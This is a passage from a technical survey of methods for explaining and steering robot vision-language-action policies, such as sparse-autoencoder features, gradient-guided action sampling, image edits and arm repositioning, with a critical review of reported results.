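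The score is a weighted sum, so it splits exactly into contributions from each feature. Suppose the gripper closes just short of a bowl. If the features for "gripper near bowl" and "gripper closing next" are both active, the policy probably estimated the distance incorrectly. If only the second is active, the policy started closing the gripper too early. These errors look the same on video but might need different fixes.

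On π0.5, the monitor ranked a failed attempt above a successful one 99.1% of the time, compared with 98.8% for a monitor that used the raw activations. That difference is negligible, although the sparse version raised half as many false alarms. The main benefit is the explanation, but its quality is limited by the quality of the list of concepts. A feature can also contribute to the alarm without having caused the failure.

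For concepts about the next movement, Ahmed and colleagues tested causation by fixing a feature at a high value while OpenVLA ran. For 12 of 14 such concepts, the arm made the named movement in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%. Random features of the same strength had no such effect. This is much stronger evidence than a word list, but moving the arm down at nearly every step, for example, doesn't accomplish a useful task.

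### Better explanations or better control

So far the extra data has helped more with explaining policies than with steering them. The only names that held in new episodes were for SAE features, not for neurons, which need no data. For steering, a simple difference between averages can do about as well as an SAE. In Grant and colleagues' filler-word test on π0.5, a direction built from 32 SAE features restored the right task in 64 of 150 episodes, while a difference between averages, computed from six rollouts per task, restored it in 74. The gap could be chance, but there is no sign of a gain from the SAE. COAST also did better than an SAE in Miao and colleagues' tests.

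More activations don't necessarily make a better SAE either. Grant and colleagues trained SAEs for π0.5 on a quarter, half and all of their recordings. The policy's success rate ranged from 78% to 92% with the SAE reconstructions, compared with 96% without an SAE, so even the SAE trained on all the recordings reduced success.

A large SAE or block dictionary can also help developers choose training data. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* describes a feature that was active when a robot recovered from a failed attempt, and traces it to less than 1.4% of the tokens in the fine-tuning data. Masking those tokens during fine-tuning removed the recovery behaviour. This gives developers precise control over what a policy learns, but only if they have the resources to retrain it.

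## Guiding action sampling and inputs from outside the network

Researchers who only want to change a robot's behavior don't need to modify the policy's activations. They can guide the actions as the policy generates them, or change its inputs.

### Adding a gradient at each sampling step

A flow-matching policy such as π0 turns noise into an action chunk in ten small steps, each along a predicted velocity $v$. Guidance adds a second push to each step. Someone first writes a score $R(A)$ that is high for the chunks they want, such as those that keep the hand away from a glass. The sampler then moves the unfinished chunk partly where the policy proposes and partly in the direction that raises the score fastest:

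$$A^{\tau+0.1} = A^{\tau} + 0.1\,\big[v(A^{\tau}, o) + \lambda\, \nabla_A R(A^{\tau})\big]$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength. The gradient comes from the score alone, so nobody has to know what any neuron does.

The method comes from image generation, and Bayes' rule explains why it makes sense. If $p(A)$ is the policy's probability of generating a chunk and $p(\text{good} \mid A)$ is the probability that the chunk meets the requirement, then

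$$\nabla \log p(A \mid \text{good}) = \nabla \log p(A) + \nabla \log p(\text{good} \mid A)$$

The policy supplies the first term on the right, and the score stands in for the second. A hand-designed score is only a rough substitute for a log-probability, which is one reason the strength needs tuning.

Suppose a glass stands at the point (0, 0) and the unfinished chunk would take the hand to (3, 4), in centimetres. That is 5 cm from the glass, and the user wants at least 10. A suitable score is $-\tfrac12(10-d)^2$ when the distance $d$ is below 10, and zero otherwise. Its gradient points straight away from the glass and has length $10 - d = 5$, so it is (3, 4). If the policy's velocity is (10, 0), one sampling step gives:

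| Strength λ | Combined velocity | New position | Distance from the glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 0) | (4, 4) | 5.7 cm |
| 5 | (25, 20) | (5.5, 6) | 8.1 cm |
| 10 | (40, 40) | (7, 8) | 10.6 cm |
| 50 | (160, 200) | (19, 24) | 30.6 cm |

A strength of 10 is about right. At a strength of 50, the hand is still perfectly safe by this score, which doesn't change beyond 10 cm. But if the demonstrations never took the hand further than 15 cm from the glass, the policy hasn't learned any movement like the one this strength produces. In the next sampling step, the network must predict a velocity for a chunk unlike anything in its training, and that prediction may not bring the hand back.

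This happened when Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) guided π0.5 on eight simulated tasks in *TraceFlow*. Without a limit on the push, the success rate fell from 56.75% to 24.25%. When they capped the push at a fifth of the policy's own velocity, the success rate was 57.75%.

OpenVLA generates its commands as tokens, so it has no sampling steps of this kind. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) describes a comparable method for such policies, which sets some of the action tokens according to a user's preference and lets the policy complete the rest.

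### How Vision-Language Steering builds its scores

Writing a score by hand for every task would be tedious, so *VLS* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to write it. The method, Vision-Language Steering, has four stages.

The method starts by finding 3D keypoints. The vision-language model identifies the relevant objects, a segmentation model outlines them, and a depth camera gives each pixel a 3D position. The method then groups points that are close together and look alike, and keeps one keypoint per group.

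Next, the vision-language model divides the task into steps, such as grasping and placing, and writes a short program for each. Each program computes a score from the keypoints and a candidate chunk, using only differentiable operations such as distances and dot products. At each sampling step, the program runs without calling the vision-language model, which would slow sampling down.

The third stage guides a whole batch of chunks as they are generated, whereas rejection sampling can only choose among finished ones. In the early steps, an extra force keeps the chunks apart so that they don't all settle on the same movement. The score's gradient then pushes each chunk toward a higher score. From time to time, the sampler also redraws the batch, choosing each chunk with a probability proportional to $e^{R}$, where $R$ is its score, so good chunks tend to be copied and bad ones dropped. Three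 chunks with scores of 0, 1 and 2 would have probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%.

Finally, the method adjusts the strength after each chunk:

$$\lambda = \lambda_{\max}\cdot \text{sigmoid}\!\left(1 - \frac{R_{\text{now}}}{R_{\text{first}}}\right)$$

The first chunk of a step gets half the maximum guidance strength, and if the score doubles, the strength falls to 27% of the maximum. This is meant to let the policy take over for fine movements, but it works only when scores are positive. If the score were minus the distance to a mug, moving the gripper from 10 cm to 2 cm from the mug would raise the strength from 50% to 69% of the maximum, even though the gripper needs the policy's precision at that range.

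The robot also goes to the next step when the score is above an upper threshold, and keeps working on the current step when the score is below a lower one. The gap between the thresholds stops it from switching back and forth.

### Results and an independent rerun

Liu and colleagues tested the method on LIBERO-PRO, which moves LIBERO's objects or changes its tasks. π0.5 succeeded in 23.7% of attempts without guidance and 36.8% with it. The gain was very uneven. Success rose from 16% to 45% on LIBERO-Object with moved objects, but only from 41% to 42% on LIBERO-Spatial.

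On CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, a guided diffusion policy moved the correct cube in 94% of attempts and operated the correct drawer, door, switch or button in 87%. The unguided rates work out to about 13% and 9%. A policy that picked one of the seven objects at random would score about 14%, so the gain may come largely from telling the robot which object to use.

On a real Franka arm with familiar objects, π0.5 scored an average of 69% with guidance, 19 percentage points more than without. When the researchers replaced a banana with a mug the policy had never seen, guidance raised the score from 0% to 40%. Each task had 20 trials, and grasping the right object counted as half a success. The 40% could therefore mean eight full successes, or sixteen correct grasps and no full successes.

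In *VG-Steer*, Bucker, Anantharam and colleagues (2026) reran the published code with a different version of π0.5 and compared it with their own method. The table gives success rates on four kinds of change in LIBERO-PRO. In every row except the last, the simulator supplied the objects' names and outlines.

| Method | New task | Moved objects | Changed objects | Reworded instruction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
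| No guidance | 26.3% | 26.3% | 83.0% | 92.3% | 56.9% |
| Vision-Language Steering | 32.0% | 27.6% | 45.8% | 61.5% | 41.7% |
| The same, gradient only | 17.3% | 21.5% | 18.3% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| VG-Steer | 40.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% | 75.0% | 53.9% |
| VG-Steer, finding objects itself | 24.8% | 24.5% | 47.5% | 55.3% | 38.0% |

The rerun found an average gain of 3.5 points instead of 13 on the first two changes, the only ones Liu and colleagues tested. Guidance made performance much worse on the other two, where π0.5 already did well. Both methods made the policy worse on average across all four changes. A user would therefore want to turn guidance on only when the policy is likely to fail, much as SteerAct does with its activation edits.

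The results also conflict on which part of the method matters. On CALVIN, Liu and colleagues found that success collapsed without the gradient, while removing the resampling had a smaller effect. In the rerun, the gradient alone was worse than no guidance. But the gradient-only version also used 10 sampling steps instead of 50, so the missing resampling may not explain the whole drop.

VG-Steer lost its entire gain when it used its own object detection. This result, in the last row, may matter most to someone with a real robot. A bad outline or depth reading misplaces a keypoint, and the gradient then steers the hand towards the wrong position. A badly written score would also misdirect the hand, even with perfect keypoints.

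Vision-Language Steering is also slow. Liu and colleagues list delay as a limitation but give no timings. In the rerun, the method took more than a second to compute each chunk, about 20 times the 61 milliseconds that the policy needs alone.

### Guidance from a single recorded attempt

VG-Steer takes its score from a recording. It looks up a successful rollout that resembles the current scene, and a vision-language model picks the distances that matter in each phase, such as the one between the gripper and a cube. The score penalises a candidate chunk when these distances $d$ depart from their values $d^*$ in the recording:

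$$R(A) = -\tfrac12 \sum_{n,t} w_n\,\big(d^{\,n}_t(A) - d^{*n}_t\big)^2$$

Here $n$ runs over the chosen distances, $t$ over the commands in the chunk, and $w_n$ is a weight that grows as the hand approaches the object.

To avoid pushing too hard, the method tries several step sizes at each sampling step and keeps the one that reduces the error most, or makes no push if none reduces it. With a fixed step size, average success on the first two changes was 23.8%, slightly below the unguided policy. Searching for the step size raised it to 35.0%, and ignoring the gradient's raw length brought it to 37.5%. Bucker and colleagues call the zero-step rule a "do-no-harm" guard, but it checks only the error in the distances, so it can't prevent harm when following those distances is the wrong thing to do.

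They also tested the whole system, including its own object detection, on a UR5 arm. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 28 demonstrations of putting cables in a bag and used one of the resulting policy's successful attempts as the recording. Across 48 cable positions, successes rose from 17 to 26 with guidance, though the difference could still be due to chance. The gain came entirely from positions moderately far from the training data, where successes rose from 8 to 17 out of 27. With or without guidance, the policy always succeeded at the nearest positions and failed at all 12 of the farthest.

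In a second test, a cable, a banana and a spoon lay on the table together. With guidance, the arm went for the named object in 23 of 24 trials, up from 13 without it, and bagged the object in 15, up from 8. The recording and the distances can guide a policy to the right place, but the policy still has to grasp the object. Detection may have worked better here than in simulation because there were only a few objects and they looked quite different from one another.

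### Removing distractions from the image

Sometimes a policy can do a task but fails because of something irrelevant on the table. *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust* (Hancock, Ren and Majumdar, 2024) introduces BYOVLA ("bring your own VLA"), a method that removes such objects from the camera image. First, a vision-language model lists everything irrelevant to the task. BYOVLA then blurs each of these objects in turn and measures how much the policy's predicted movements change. If the average change is at least 2 mm, an image editor paints the object out. For backgrounds, BYOVLA adds noise instead of blur and recolours the region if the average change is at least 1 mm.

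Octo, an older open policy, put a carrot on a plate in 67% of trials when the table was clear. Distracting objects lowered that rate by 40 points, and the edits restored it. With OpenVLA, distractions cut the success rate for putting an eggplant in a pot from 100% to 60%, and the edits recovered 20 to 25 points. The vision-language model often missed the silver lids on the stove, which probably explains part of the remaining gap. Most conditions had only 15 trials.

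Octo did worse when the researchers painted out every irrelevant object without checking which ones affected it. Its training images contained clutter, so an unnaturally empty kitchen was probably unfamiliar too. One pass of the method takes about two seconds, not counting the initial query to the vision-language model. The researchers lowered the threshold from 5 mm to 2 mm after a few trials in their kitchen, so the method also needed some robot time.

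A more recent method, described in *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (2026), saves time by preparing the clean background once per episode and reusing it, though the stored background could become outdated if something moves during the task. The method also leaves a margin around the target so that the editor doesn't erase part of the target.

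### Comparing the image with and without the target

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, erase the target instead of the distractions. They run the policy on the real image $o$ and on a copy $\hat o$ without the target, then favour the actions that depend on seeing it:

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi(a \mid o)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid o)}{\pi(a \mid \hat o)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

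Suppose the policy gives a 40% probability to reaching for a can and 60% to reaching for a familiar spot on the table. Without the can in the image, the probabilities become 10% and 90%. With $\alpha = 1$, the new weights are $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$ and $0.6 \times \tfrac23 = 0.4$, so the probability of reaching for the can rises to 80%. DeLock similarly exaggerates the difference between two instructions.

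OpenVLA outputs these probabilities directly. For π0, Wu and colleagues estimate them from 24 sampled chunks, treating each dimension of the movement as independent. This assumption is crude because the correct sideways movement often depends on how far forward the arm goes.

Over nine simulated tasks with 300 trials each, average success rose from 16.8% to 25.3% for OpenVLA, from 13.8% to 17.9% for Octo and from 63.9% to 69.6% for π0. Wu and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but not every task improved, and Octo's success at closing a drawer fell from 31% to 21%. On six real tasks, π0's success improved by 108% in relative terms. For stacking cubes, success doubled, but only from one in 20 trials to two. Tasks took 24% longer on average.

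An image with the target missing may also confuse a policy in ways unrelated to the target. *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) warns that hiding a VLA's instruction or joint readings often leads to unintended actions if the VLA was never trained with such inputs missing. Its remedy, fine-tuning the policy with some inputs missing, is not training-free.

### Moving the arm to a familiar position

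A method can also change a policy's camera images by moving the robot's arm, without editing the images themselves. *Correcting Where, Preserving How* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, a different team from TraceFlow's) reports that VLAs often go to the wrong object but can still grasp the right one once the hand is near it. Its method, ReGuide, predicts from the policy's commands which object the hand is heading for. If that is the wrong object, or if the hand stops making progress, an ordinary controller moves the hand to a starting position above the right one. The policy then continues from what its cameras show there.

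Simulated tasks tested new combinations of familiar objects, destinations and scenes, along with some unfamiliar objects. π0.5 alone succeeded on 39.0% of these tasks. With ReGuide it succeeded on 94.5%, and its success on the original tasks hardly changed. These results used exact object positions from the simulator. With ordinary object detection, the rate fell to 87.5%, a much smaller drop than VG-Steer's. On a real xArm6, ReGuide raised success on new combinations and unfamiliar objects from 15 to 90 out of 100. CAG, a method from Fang and colleagues that exaggerates the effect of the instruction, reached 41.4% on the new simulated tasks and reduced success on the original ones from 94.0% to 81.4%.

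A lot of this is conventional robot engineering. Moving the hand to a fixed height above the right object or destination gave 68.5% success. But the policy also contributes, because success fell from 94.5% to 38.1% when the researchers replaced its commands after the first handover with a routine that descends and closes the gripper.

ReGuide requires the position and size of every relevant object. It also requires the demonstrations that trained the policy, which supply the starting positions and safe speeds. A laboratory that downloaded a policy without its training data would have to record some demonstrations.

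### Trained critics and banks of past attempts

The methods described so far use hand-written or automatically generated scores, or geometry from a few recordings. Other methods learn from the policy's successes and failures, which leaves the policy frozen but requires another trained network.

In *Guided Action Flow*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic, a network that predicts how likely a chunk is to lead to success given the images and the arm's position. They collected 40 labelled rollouts for each of six real tasks. The critic learned from finished chunks, so at each sampling step they extrapolated to the finished chunk before following the critic's gradient. SmolVLA's success rate rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, with 240 attempts per condition. Under different lighting or with an extra object on the table, it rose from 34.2% to 49.2%.

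On three of the tasks, random pushes with the same size limit, used as a control, lowered success by 13 points, while the critic raised it by 25, so the direction of the push seems to matter. The corrections were surprisingly small, typically 3% to 5% as large as the difference between two chunks the policy might generate anyway. In an offline test, they changed the joint commands by about a thousandth of a normalised unit. If a unit is half a radian, that moves the end of a one-metre arm by about half a millimetre. It is hard to see how such small changes could affect so many attempts, so the result needs repeating.

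*DynaGuide* (2025) trains a network that predicts the outcome of a chunk of actions. The user supplies images of wanted and unwanted outcomes, and the network's gradient steers action sampling towards the wanted ones and away from the others.

TraceFlow stores past attempts in a bank, each marked only as a success or a failure. A small trained network finds recorded moments that resemble the current one. The sampler then pulls the action chunk towards what the robot did next in successful attempts and pushes it away from what it did in failed ones. Both effects fade out before the last sampling steps, so the policy alone handles the final details.

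The clearest gain was on a real robot packing three fruits in a fixed order. Correct packings rose from 21 to 39 out of 50, and to 47 after the researchers added the robot's own new attempts to the bank. Attempts in the wrong order fell from 20 to 2 and then to none. In simulation, only certain tasks benefited, and the average over 26 long tasks stayed at about 35%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stored movements can't help when the policy lacks information about earlier events, such as how many times it has already done something. With a different policy, uncapped guidance scored higher than capped guidance on tasks that depend on order.

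### Comparison with activation steering

The table sets these methods beside the linear controller of Buurmeijer and colleagues, which edits activations.

| Method | Access to the policy | What else it needs | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-Language Steering | Each sampling step | Depth camera, vision-language model | About 20 times the normal computation |
| VG-Steer | Each sampling step | The same, plus one successful rollout | 12 ms per chunk; on the robot also 113 ms for perception and 30 s of setup |
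| BYOVLA | Images in, actions out | Vision-language model, image editor, a few trials | About 2 s per pass |
| Policy Contrastive Decoding | Images in, probabilities or many samples out | Object detector, image editor | Tasks take 24% longer |
| ReGuide | Actions out, direct control of the arm | Object positions, training demonstrations | 0.2 ms per decision |
| Guided Action Flow | Each sampling step, image features | 40 labelled rollouts per task, a trained critic | Not reported |
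| TraceFlow | Each sampling step, internal state | Labelled attempts, a trained retrieval network | Not reported |
| Linear controller | Activations | 50 labelled rollouts | About 1% |

A customer who receives only finished actions from a hosted policy can't use most of these methods, but could use BYOVLA or ReGuide. Guided sampling requires access to the unfinished chunks, though not to the weights or most of the activations.

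External scores are most precise when the goal is geometric, because the user can state it in centimetres. They can also handle some choices that seemed to need internal steering, such as picking up a banana instead of a fork. Once a detector locates the banana, the score can be based on distance to it. VG-Steer did this with a banana and a spoon, without labelled attempts for each choice. Activation steering has an advantage when the detector fails, because it needs no separate estimate of where the objects are.

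Guided sampling has more trouble with preferences that have no obvious geometry. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026) argues that it can handle a preference only if a gradient or a checker can express it approximately. Even a clear score, such as distance from a glass, influences the robot's actions without enforcing the preference, and task success doesn't show whether the guidance worked. *OmniGuide* (2026) therefore counts collisions separately, since a robot can hit furniture repeatedly and still finish its task.

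External guidance is also easier to inspect. Anyone who can read the program can see why it pushed the hand to the right, whereas researchers have to test a direction in a 2,048-number activation to learn what it does. But reading the program doesn't reveal what the policy represents. A guided robot may keep away from a glass even if the policy doesn't represent the glass at all, because the score supplies the location and the distance.

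Experiments from outside the network can still reveal something about a policy's behaviour. BYOVLA's blurring shows which objects affect the commands, and ReGuide's handover shows that π0.5 can still grasp an object it would not have approached. Neither shows where in the network these behaviours arise. To find out whether the policy itself represents the glass, researchers would have to change its activations, as they did with the apple and the banana.
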